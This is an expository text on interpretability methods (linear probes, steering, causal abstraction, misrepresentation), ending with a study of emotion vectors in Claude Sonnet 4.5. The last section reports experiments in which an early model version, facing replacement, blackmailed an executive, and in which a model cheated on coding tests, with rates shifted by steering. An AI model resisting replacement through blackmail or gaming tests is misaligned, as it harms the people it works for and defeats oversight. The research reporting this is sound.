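Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation. Linear probes for black and white had been at most 75% accurate. But the players alternate, and a linear probe for "mine" (the colour of whoever moves next) and "yours" (the other colour) was up to 99.6% accurate. Adding the probe's direction for a square was enough to flip the disc there, with an average of 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without intervention. The reference structure had been almost right, but it labelled discs as black or white instead of by whether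 they belonged to the player moving next.

The usual reading of these results is only partly right. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises it as the network first updating its board and then using the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were readable at an earlier layer than the complete board in more and more positions. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the board in late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding moves, only one of which uses the board.

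### Using a feature and using a relation

How an edit to one square changes the legal moves depends on the surrounding squares, so Othello-GPT must combine its features. Swapping one song's position to change its date does not test whether a model combines features in this way.

To test for a relation, we could ask the model which of two songs is older and shift both songs' positions forward by ten years. The answer should stay the same if the model compares the two positions, but it might change if the model only checks whether the first song is from before 1980.

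In an early experiment on relations, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, traced how GPT2-Medium, a small language model from 2019, answered a question about the capital of Poland. Up to layer 18, the activation at the last token decoded to "Poland". The feed-forward part of layer 19 added a vector, and the activation then decoded to "Warsaw". They then ran the model on meaningless text that repeated the name of another country, and replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with this one vector. After "China", the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

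Across countries, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third, and became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases. Similar vectors made words uppercase in 53.5% of cases and put verbs in the past tense in 7.8%. The method worked only for relations that pair each item with exactly one other.

The same vector works for many countries, which suggests that the model uses a constant offset between countries and capitals. But a vector that only made city names more likely might produce similar results, because "Beijing" is a likely city after several mentions of China. One of the errors, Vienna as the capital of Armenia, would fit this explanation.

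Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, isolated a relation more carefully. Their prompts say that an event runs from January to March, and that this is as long as from May to some other month. The model has to find the gap between the first two months, $B-A$, and add it to the third, $C$. They ran the model on every combination of months, and for each pair $A$ and $B$ calculated

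$$h_{AB}=\bar h(A,B)-\mu-h_A-h_B.$$

Here $\bar h(A,B)$ is the activation averaged over all values of $C$, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the separate effects of the two months. What remains depends only on the combination of $A$ and $B$.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing this term did the most damage around layers 15 to 17. From layer 18 on, the model depended on a term for all three months together, which was organised by the answer. When Arora and colleagues replaced the term for one gap with the term for a gap four months longer, the answer tended to move by four months. A term taken from prompts about hours also worked in prompts about months.

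The terms for the other two pairs, $B$ with $C$ and $C$ with $A$, were organised just as neatly by the gap between the months, but removing them had little effect. Control prompts suggest that this organisation can arise simply because the months appear together. So a network can preserve a relation well without using it.

The experiment does not show how the model works out the gap between two months. It may compare their positions on a circle, or it may have learned the gap for each pair separately. The circle would be a structural representation of the calendar only in the first case.

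### Concept hierarchies

A taxonomy is a harder test because it contains many relations at once. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They learned a linear map from the activation for an item to the activation for its parent, the category directly above it, and ran the map backwards to get a direction for each parent.

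*Accuracy* was the share of items whose activation pointed most strongly towards the right parent. To measure *causality*, they subtracted the true parent's direction and added another parent's. For Paris, for example, they replaced France's direction with Germany's and counted a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. They included only items the models had already placed correctly. The table shows two of the four models.

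| | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, causality | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B, accuracy | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B, causality | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Across all models and subjects, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98, while causality was mostly between 0.35 and 0.7 and fell as low as 0.12. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the correct parent was easy to read out, but the directions used to read it out gave hardly any control over the model's answer.

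Sakata and colleagues also tested whether an edit carries over to the rest of the hierarchy. If Tokyo's parent changes from Japan to France, its region should become Western Europe and its continent Europe. If the new parent is China, the region and continent should stay the same. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, the region and the continent each stayed the same in 85% of the cases where they should have. When all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%.

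These results only partly match the hierarchy. If the three figures cover the same places, then in at least a third of cases the continent changed but the country did not, so the change of continent can't have resulted from a change of country in those cases. The direction for France may well contain a component for Europe that changes the continent even when the rest of the direction fails to change the country.

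### Why the same direction works in one context and fails in another

In October 2026, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out what determines the effect of a small push. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let $r_c$ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. A small step along $v$ changes the scores from which the model calculates these probabilities by $J_hv$, where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. The change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is then approximately

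$$\sigma_p(J_hv)\times\sigma_p(r_c)\times\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c,J_hv),$$

with standard deviations and the correlation weighted by $p$.

*Capacity*, the first factor, measures how much the push changes the output. *Responsiveness* depends only on the context. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of $q$, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is one half but 0.01 when $q$ is one in ten thousand. A push towards the 1990s is therefore unlikely to produce a year in the middle of a recipe. *Alignment* is the correlation, and measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

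They tested 50 concepts in four models and compared the top and bottom quarters of cases on each factor. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the push could make the concept less likely. The best direction for a concept also varied between contexts. The best direction for one context kept at most about 40% of the possible alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers.

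A failed addition is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature, especially if the researcher tried only a few contexts. Low responsiveness is less likely to explain the failures with hierarchies, because that test compared two labels, and their relative probability can change even if both are improbable. Low capacity or alignment could still explain those failures.

Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only directions with high capacity. Median accuracy at detecting concepts was 90.4%, down from 93.8% with ordinary probes, but steering improved by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Ordinary probes apparently rely partly on directions that have little effect on later layers.

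### Controls

The usual control for an intervention is a random direction of the same length. In Llama 3.1 8B, random directions succeeded in 0.14% of Sakata and colleagues' edits, compared with 56% for the learned ones. This rules out that any change of that length would work, but it is an easy test to pass. Shafran and Geva found that the output is sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 to 47 directions out of thousands, so a random change mostly has little effect. A stricter control would apply a different edit of the same kind. For example, replacing Spain with Italy in the activation for Paris should not make Germany more likely than France.

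*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests sparse autoencoder latents against matched controls. The researchers chose latents that fired at least four times as often as expected before a particular token, and removed each from the activations. They counted a latent as supported if removing it harmed predictions of that token clearly more than other predictions. For each latent, they repeated the test with others that fired about as often and as strongly but had a different label. The test supported 45% of the 405 chosen latents and 0.5% of the controls, which suggests that the labels were informative even though most of the chosen latents failed.

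The test itself could have caused those failures, so the researchers also ran *positive controls*, which were directions they had calculated to affect the token. In the smaller of their two models, the removal test detected 90% of these controls. In the larger model, removing a control often had the wrong effect, so we can conclude little from a latent's failure there. Even the 90% rate may overstate the test's sensitivity, because the researchers chose the controls for their strong effects. Adding latents where they were normally inactive gave supporting results for 65% of them, which is another reason not to treat a failed removal as conclusive.

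An intervention can also change too much. If changing a song's date from 1975 to 1995 also changes the artist the model names, the direction may represent a whole style of music, not just a date. Causal editing tests therefore include a check that other facts stay the same, but an edit that has little effect passes easily. In the tests on hierarchies, a baseline method preserved 86% to 87% of the regions and continents that should not change, largely because it rarely changed anything.

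Strong pushes can also create activations that the network never produces. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that Shafran and Geva's pushes added went to tokens already in the top 2.5%. In Llama and Mistral, less likely tokens gained much probability only once the text had begun to break down. The output after a very strong push is poor evidence about normal processing, though an unusual activation can still be meaningful, as Othello-GPT's success with impossible boards shows.

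### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Even a swap with modest values can mislead. Makelov and colleagues show how with a direction made of two unrelated parts. Take an activation with two numbers, $(x,y)$. The first differs between inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second can change the output, but it is normally always zero. Input $A$ gives $(1,0)$ and input $B$ gives $(-1,0)$. Now swap along the diagonal, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The positions are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so

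$$h_B'=(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1).$$

The second number changes from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if the swap had transferred a feature. But the second number was not 1 for either input. The swap activated a dormant pathway by using a difference that the network does not use.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They searched for the most effective direction and found one in a layer that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions probably exist in many layers, and that swaps in the running total passed between layers are less vulnerable to this problem than swaps inside a feed-forward part.

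One warning sign is that swapping the whole activation changes the output less than swapping along one direction. In the example, a full swap gives $(1,0)$ and leaves the output unchanged.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

So far, the alignment maps have been directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some concepts seem to lie along curves. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activation, look up the value the algorithm would compute, and send each swapped value to an activation that yields the required output.

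This also happens in practice. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The made-up relation among the macaque neurons posed the same difficulty, but here the map is arbitrary, and intervening on the network no longer reveals that.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and a linear map could miss a feature that lies along a curve. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be. But they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on, which suggests comparing the trained network with an untrained copy. A researcher who needs a nonlinear map can fit the same kind of map to both, and count only the amount by which accuracy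 is higher on the trained network.

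## Telling a mistaken representation from a partial one

A network can use a feature even when the feature has the wrong value, so interventions alone don't explain a mismatch between a feature and its label. In the earlier example, a latent labelled "legal text" fired on 90 passages, nine of which were not legal. Suppose those nine were formal letters of complaint. There are at least three possible explanations:

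- *A mistake*: the latent represents legal text, and it misrepresents the letters as legal.
- *A broader content*: the latent represents formal writing, and it is right about the letters.
- *A partial match*: the latent's firings correspond to legal text among contracts, recipes and football reports, but on formal letters they indicate nothing, because later layers ignore the latent there.

The latent's precision is 0.90 in every case, because precision is measured against whatever label the researcher chose. Labelling more passages would make that figure more exact but would not show whether "legal text" was the right label.

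### The disjunction problem

Suppose you see a cow at night and mistake it for a horse. A brain state that usually occurs when you see a horse has now occurred because of a cow. We would like to say that the state means "horse" and is wrong this time. But if a state means whatever tends to cause it, this one means "horse, or cow at night", and then it isn't wrong. We can make any error disappear by adding its cause to the content with an "or", which is why Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

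Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores cannot tell a mistaken representation from a partial one. Two models that both confused cows at night with horses would get a higher similarity score because they shared the mistake. Landau and Keren direct this argument at the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that larger models arrange inputs in increasingly similar ways because they all approximate one reality. They also cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the reported similarity disappeared after they corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

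A common answer, which goes back to the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan, appeals to function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even if it has stopped, because pumping blood is why natural selection preserved hearts. Similarly, a brain state could have the function of indicating horses and malfunction when a cow triggers it. Networks did not evolve, but Landau and Keren follow Shea in thinking that learning from feedback can also create functions.

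*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between Wentworth and Petersen, complains that most interpretability research doesn't deal with misrepresentation. For example, researchers look for a vector that is active if and only if horses are involved. If the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses, the vector that really represents horses will also be active for those cows, so it will fail this test and seem to have mixed meanings. Wentworth and Petersen suggest asking what training optimised the vector to do, as well as what it does, although Wentworth is not sure that this is the right account of function.

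One reader of the dialogue objected that past selection may not determine whether a representation is mistaken or partial. If none of your ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against responding to one. Another noted that training optimises the whole network, so a later component may catch the error, and that the measurement may be at fault. A sparse autoencoder latent could fire on a cow even if the network's own horse detector did not. A third thought the label was too narrow, since "looks like a horse" would fit every case.

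In experiments, the most useful way to tell a mistaken representation from a partial one is to look at what the observer predicts. Someone who sees a cow in the dark and confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse is mistaken, while someone who thinks a horse and a cow are equally likely has only a partial representation. For a network, the equivalent test is to check what later layers do with the feature.

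### Correcting a value and corrupting it

Under Harding's definition, an activation misrepresents a property of an input if changing the activation towards the property's true value improves the model's output. The researcher uses several probes as stand-ins for the later layers. The change must move all their predictions towards the true value, while predictions from probes for other properties stay roughly the same. For example, a model might call a letter of complaint a contract. After the change, the probes should predict "not legal" but still "formal". If the model then calls it a letter, the original activation misrepresented it as legal. If nobody can change "legal" without also changing "formal", Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of the two the network represents.

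This definition doesn't quite distinguish a mistaken representation from a missing one. Suppose the probes were undecided about the letter and gave "legal" a probability of one half. Moving them towards "not legal" could still improve the answer by supplying missing information. Harding distinguishes misrepresentation from having no representation by asking whether the activations carry information about the property across the whole task, but a partial match could carry plenty of information overall and none about formal letters.

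In a later version of the paper, Harding describes an incorrect representation as one that leads later processing to treat the input as having a label it doesn't have. This suggests a stricter test. Before the correction, the activation should indicate a particular wrong value, and the output should be wrong in the way that value predicts.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the reverse experiment, in which a researcher inserts a wrong value. In its example, a system is given two shapes and two faces and has to decide whether the shapes are the same, whether the faces have the same expression, and whether those two answers agree. If both faces are smiling but a researcher sets the variable for "same expression" to "different", the final answer should become wrong. This would show that a wrong value produces the matching wrong answer, but not that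 the network ever arrives at the wrong value by itself. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) interprets Harding's criterion as requiring that researchers can intervene on a representation. That seems too weak, since they can set any activation to any value.

The disjunction problem also arises when we decide which algorithm a network follows. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of shapes, which it treats as the same although they differ. We can call this an error, or we can write a second algorithm that includes the exception and fits the network perfectly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives two reasons for sometimes preferring the simple algorithm. The simple algorithm may predict new cases better, and if the larger system tends to correct the odd answer as an error, it also describes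 what the network is moving towards.

The description "legal text, or a letter of complaint" fits all 90 of the latent's firings, but it also predicts that the latent will fire on new letters of complaint and not on, say, letters of resignation. If we have to keep adding exceptions, the description is only a list of past firings.

### Yetman's objection

Yetman thinks that misrepresentation should not be a criterion, because neither accuracy nor inaccuracy explains behaviour by itself. A driver who uses only the highways will do as well with a map of Toronto that gets everything except the highways wrong as with a perfect map. A driver who always holds a perfect map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation enable *robust* behaviour, which persists through small changes in circumstances, whether or not it succeeds.

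Harding's reason for the criterion was that it helps explain failures, but the later version of the paper makes a more cautious claim than the one Yetman attacks. That version counts misrepresentation as one source of failure among others and says that treating an input as something it isn't will usually, but not always, make the output worse.

The maps show that we can't infer misrepresentation from failure, or accuracy from success. They are a weaker argument against requiring that misrepresentation be *possible*. To describe the first map, Yetman has to say that it depicts the side streets incorrectly, and this error explains what will happen when the driver leaves the highway. In a network, a wrong value needs correcting, but if later layers misuse a correct value, the repair has to be made elsewhere.

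Sometimes the error is the researcher's rather than the model's. Yetman describes a study in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The probes worked well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training data, not that the model misrepresented the negated statements as true.

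### Using the model's own errors

A model's ordinary mistakes can help us choose between these explanations, because they occur without anyone pushing its activations to unusual values. We can collect inputs that the model gets wrong, measure the feature on each, and check whether its value predicts which wrong answer the model gives. Questions with several possible wrong answers are best, since a feature that merely correlates with difficulty could predict that the model will fail but not how.

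Suppose we ask a model what type of document each passage is, and collect 100 formal letters that it assigns to the wrong type, such as "legal document", "news report" or "essay". The latent fires on 50 of them. We ask separately whether each letter is formal. The counts in this table are invented and show roughly what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Called "legal", latent fires | Called "legal", latent silent | Called "formal", latent fires | Called "formal", latent silent |
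|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents legal text, mistakenly | 42 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Represents formal writing, correctly | 14 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Matches legal text only in part | 14 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

If the latent represents legal text, the wrong answer "legal document" should be more common when it fires, and probably so should "formal", since legal documents are usually formal. If it represents formal writing, only the answers about formality should depend on whether it fires. If its firings on letters indicate nothing, neither answer should depend on them.

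Real counts would be harder to interpret. A model might use formality as a shortcut for recognizing legal text, and a latent for formal writing would then produce the pattern in the top row. We can check this with informal legal text, such as a chatty email that accepts a contract. A latent for legal text should fire on the email, unless it is one of the many legal texts the latent misses. A latent for formal writing should not.

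We also need to look at the letters the model gets right. If the latent fires on another 900 letters and the model classifies all of them correctly, later layers must usually override it or not use it, and the 42 errors give a misleading picture of what the latent does. Something else could also cause both the firing and the wrong answer, so the last step is to apply Harding's correction to those 42 letters and see whether the model stops classifying them as legal.

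The same procedure works for misses. If the latent does not activate on a contract and the model classifies the contract as not legal, the missing activation may be a mistake. But if the model still gives the right answer, the information is probably elsewhere in the network, as it was when the latent for words that start with S did not activate on "short".

### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

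All of this assumes we know the right answer. In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026) studied a case with two candidate answers. They told models that the calendar had been redefined and gave a scrambled order of the days of the week as the only valid one, then asked questions such as which day comes one step after Monday. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged them for each day over many questions, and used RSA to compare the layout of the seven days with both the scrambled order and the ordinary one.

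At one layer, they also replaced the activation for the day in the question with the activation for another day, and checked whether the model now named the day that follows the replacement in the prompt's order. The chance level is about 0.14. The table shows the success rate at each model's best layer for four of their eight models.

| Model | RSA with the prompt's order | RSA with the ordinary week | Swap follows the prompt's order |
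|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

In the two large models, the layout clearly followed the prompt, though less strongly when the prompt only mentioned a day or told a short story about it. When the prompt arranged the weekdays in a family tree instead of a cycle, the layout followed their depth in the tree. When the prompt contained an ordinary calendar, the same swaps produced the next day in the ordinary week.

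David and Fomin conclude that the map a capable model uses comes from the context. The swaps support part of this, because they show that the model combines the day's identity with the order in the prompt. But a model could do that without the circular layout, by finding the day in the list and reading off the next item. They acknowledge that the swaps don't show which direction in the geometry matters. Qwen-9B gives another reason for caution, since its answers after a swap mostly followed the prompt while its layout was closer to the ordinary week. This comparison is inexact, because the swaps tested only one step and the layout was averaged over questions about one to six steps.

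Their measurements also can't show whether a model builds the new map for weekdays from scratch or rearranges a stored one. For ordinary nouns such as "apple" and "river", which have no usual order, it must build one from scratch.

Gemma-31B's layout was a good match for the order the prompt asked for, but it scored −0.03 against the ordinary week. If we had used the ordinary week as the reference structure, that score would have looked like a complete failure to represent the days. The model had also kept the stored order, because the layout at the token for the day itself still followed the ordinary week. So "the model represents the order of the weekdays" can be true at one token and false at another in the same prompt. As with the capital of Poland, whether a mismatch counts as a mistake depends on the task.

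Weaker models sometimes answered using the ordinary order of the days instead of the scrambled order in the prompt. Such a model may have misrepresented the prompt's order, or it may have represented the ordinary week correctly and used it for the wrong question. David and Fomin found that models with a cleaner layout also answered one-step questions more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight models. This correlation compares whole models, so it can't explain any particular wrong answer. To explain individual errors, we would have to give one of the weaker models many scrambled weeks and check whether its layout for each week predicts which wrong day it names.

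## A full example: emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) is an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had released the previous September. It is a good case for trying out all of these tests because the researchers read out, compared and changed the same set of directions.

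### How the researchers found the directions

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers told the model to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms.

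They then ran the same model on the stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, the *emotion vector* is

$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{k}\bar h_k.$$

The stories for each emotion cover the same topics, so the subtraction should remove most of what the topics contribute. To remove other confounds, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions that together account for half of the variance in these activations, and subtracted each vector's component along them. Their main findings held without this second step. Most results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

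The vehicle is therefore a direction, and its proposed content is the concept of an emotion that is relevant at the current point in the text, whoever has the emotion. The "afraid" vector can be active when the one who is afraid is a character in a story, the user or the Assistant, the persona in which the model replies. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that is modelled on human emotion and driven by these representations, and they say that this does not imply subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also interprets the evidence as concerning concepts of emotion, not complete artificial emotions.

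The reference structure consists of human ratings for 45 of the words and intuitions about which emotions belong together. The researchers call the match coarse and don't set a figure for it.

### Emotional content in new text

To see whether the vectors work outside the stories, the researchers ran the model on a large collection of public documents and conversations and looked at the passages where each vector was most active. These passages illustrated the corresponding emotions, but the researchers don't report precision or recall.

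Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone whose dog had died that morning. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out just before the model's reply. The "loving" vector was active for all 12, including a message about a burglar. If the vector is supposed to describe the message, its activation on the burglar message is a false firing. They suggest that the "loving" activation reflects the caring reply the model is about to give. This fits their finding that activations just before the reply predict its emotional tone better ($r=0.87$) than activations at the end of the user's message do ($r=0.59$).

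The best check for nuisance attributes changes only a number in the prompt. A user reports taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and the dose varies from safe to life-threatening. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that as the dose rises, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector becomes less active. Vocabulary can't explain this because the words barely change.

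High accuracy alone would not have been enough, as a failed probe from the same study shows. The researchers trained this probe to detect an emotion that a speaker has but may not be expressing. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers concluded that it had probably overfitted.

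*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model without assistant training, using 205,200 new stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports more detailed figures on natural text. The passages of natural text that activated the vectors most strongly were usually emotional, but the single strongest token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word in about 52% of cases, compared with 66% for random directions. Of the 148 documents that contained the emotion word itself, only 9 had their peak activation on that word.

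Similar emotions were also hard to tell apart at these extremes. The 320 top passages for sixteen fear-related vectors had only 72 distinct peaks, and Hollowell compares the whole group to a detector for racing hearts. The story prompt may have caused this, since it asked for bodily sensations. Bodily symptoms are an obvious nuisance attribute for fear, and a simple test would compare frightened characters with people who are out of breath from running.

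### What the words alone provide

The ban on emotion words doesn't remove the vocabulary that goes with an emotion. A story about desperation can mention debts, arrests and begging without using the word "desperate". Barenholtz tested how well such vocabulary predicts the emotion, using 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote under the same prompt. A classifier that averaged static word vectors picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics. Always choosing the most common emotion would have been right for 11%. A version that used the static vector for each emotion's name, instead of learning from stories, was right 28% to 33% of the time.

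The original stories are not public, and a smaller model may rely more on stock phrases, so these figures may not hold for Claude's stories. But given these figures, recognising emotions in such stories is weak evidence for anything beyond word associations. The Tylenol test is much better evidence, and Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors can't address it.

### How closely the geometry follows human ratings

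Psychologists often describe emotions by *valence*, how pleasant they are, and *arousal*, how intense or activated they are. Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of points varies most, to the 171 vectors. They compared the vectors' positions on the first two axes with ratings that James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. The first axis correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

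With only 45 words, these figures are imprecise. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and 0.46 to 0.80 for arousal. When the researchers asked Claude to rate the same words, its answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.92 and 0.90. Unless Claude had memorised the published ratings, a correlation of about 0.9 was achievable, so disagreement among the human raters probably doesn't explain why the two main axes score lower, especially for arousal.

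The next table compares the result with Gemma's. For the baseline in the last column, Hollowell ran the same procedure on the same stories using only Gemma's input embeddings, which are its token vectors before the first layer.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma, input embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis and valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Second axis and arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
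| Variance on the first axis | about 27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Variance on the second axis | about 14% | 13.4% | 14.5% |

Much of the geometry is present before Gemma does any processing. The similarities between emotions in the input embeddings matched those at the main layer with a score of 0.88, and "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Arousal was the main exception. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that a simple embedding of the stories, or even of the emotion words, might show similar structure, and they treated the geometry as a sanity check on the vectors.

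The groups of emotions match human intuition more loosely. The researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters. Some are what most people would expect, such as one for anger and hostility, but others are odd. "Infatuated" and "nostalgic" are in a cluster named "Despair and Shame", and "vengeful" is with "proud" instead of "angry". The researchers had no human sorting of the same words to compare the clusters with, so they didn't measure how well the two match.

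The first two axes also leave about 59% of the variance among Claude's vectors unexplained, and the researchers did not compare this remainder with human data. Russell and Mehrabian's ratings include a third dimension, dominance, which measures how much someone feels in control. Dominance helps to separate anger from fear, which are both unpleasant and intense, but neither study tested it. The words, stories and ratings were all in English, so the results don't show whether the match holds for emotion concepts in other languages.

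### Where the replications differ

Gemma's valence correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.85, so it is compatible with Claude's. It stayed fairly steady across the later layers.

Arousal was less stable. In Gemma's early and middle layers, its correlation with the second axis switched between positive and negative, becoming reliably positive only from layer 27 of 46. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second axis in about two-thirds of them, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated, although the main reported correlation is almost identical to Claude's.

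This also explains an apparent conflict with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which covers two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1-8B. According to Hollowell, no single axis in those models correlated with arousal above 0.54, but that study used only 27 emotions. A fit combining several axes reached 0.87 there and 0.89 in Gemma. So these models seem to encode arousal, but not reliably as one of the main axes. Hollowell also cites work by van der Ben and colleagues in which the best arousal correlations were 0.17 to 0.21 with one set of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 with another.

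The difference between Gemma's and Claude's clusters may be mostly noise. Hollowell compared groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Gemma's clusters agreed with Claude's at 0.66 on average. But when Hollowell reran the clustering on Gemma from different random starts, the results agreed with one another at only 0.69.

Hollowell also reports that pairs of Gemma's vectors with higher cosine similarity were more strongly active together on natural text, with a correlation of 0.907 between the two measures. This match is less impressive than it looks, because two directions with a high cosine will tend to be active together on almost any text. If activations varied equally in every direction, the two measures would be exactly the same.

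Claude wrote the stories for both the original study and the replication, so some of the agreement between Claude and Gemma may come from how Claude writes about emotions. Repeating the procedure with stories written by people would test this.

### What changed when researchers added the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors to Claude's activations in several experiments. They give the strength of each added vector as a fraction of an activation's average length. In the simplest experiment, they added a vector at strength 0.5 while the model completed "He feels". This made the matching emotion word more likely and the others less likely.

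To test the model's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The scores ranged from 521 for giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack to 2,885 for admitting uncertainty. Activities with higher scores activated the "blissful" vector more ($r=0.71$) and the "hostile" vector less ($r=-0.74$). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

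Adding the vectors at this strength also left the model unable to properly describe the activity it was reading about. When asked what it is like to defraud elderly people, it talked about "spreading happiness" and didn't mention fraud. Some of the change in preferences may therefore come from the model losing track of the options, but confusion alone wouldn't explain the pattern across emotions. Across 35 vectors, the effect of adding a vector correlated with how well its ordinary activity had predicted preferences ($r=0.85$), which itself correlated with the emotion's valence ($r=0.76$).

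The best-known experiments used pushes a tenth as strong. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. This experiment used an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without a push, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at strength 0.05 raised this to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero.

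In another experiment, the model had to write code for tests it could not pass without cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted "desperate" at strength 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. For "calm", the rate was about 65% when they subtracted it and about 10% when they added it.

The effect on blackmail probably depends on which vector is added, not just on the size of the addition. The "desperate" and "calm" vectors had opposite effects. The researchers also extracted a separate set of vectors from dialogues where a speaker hides an emotion, and adding those had little or no effect on blackmail.

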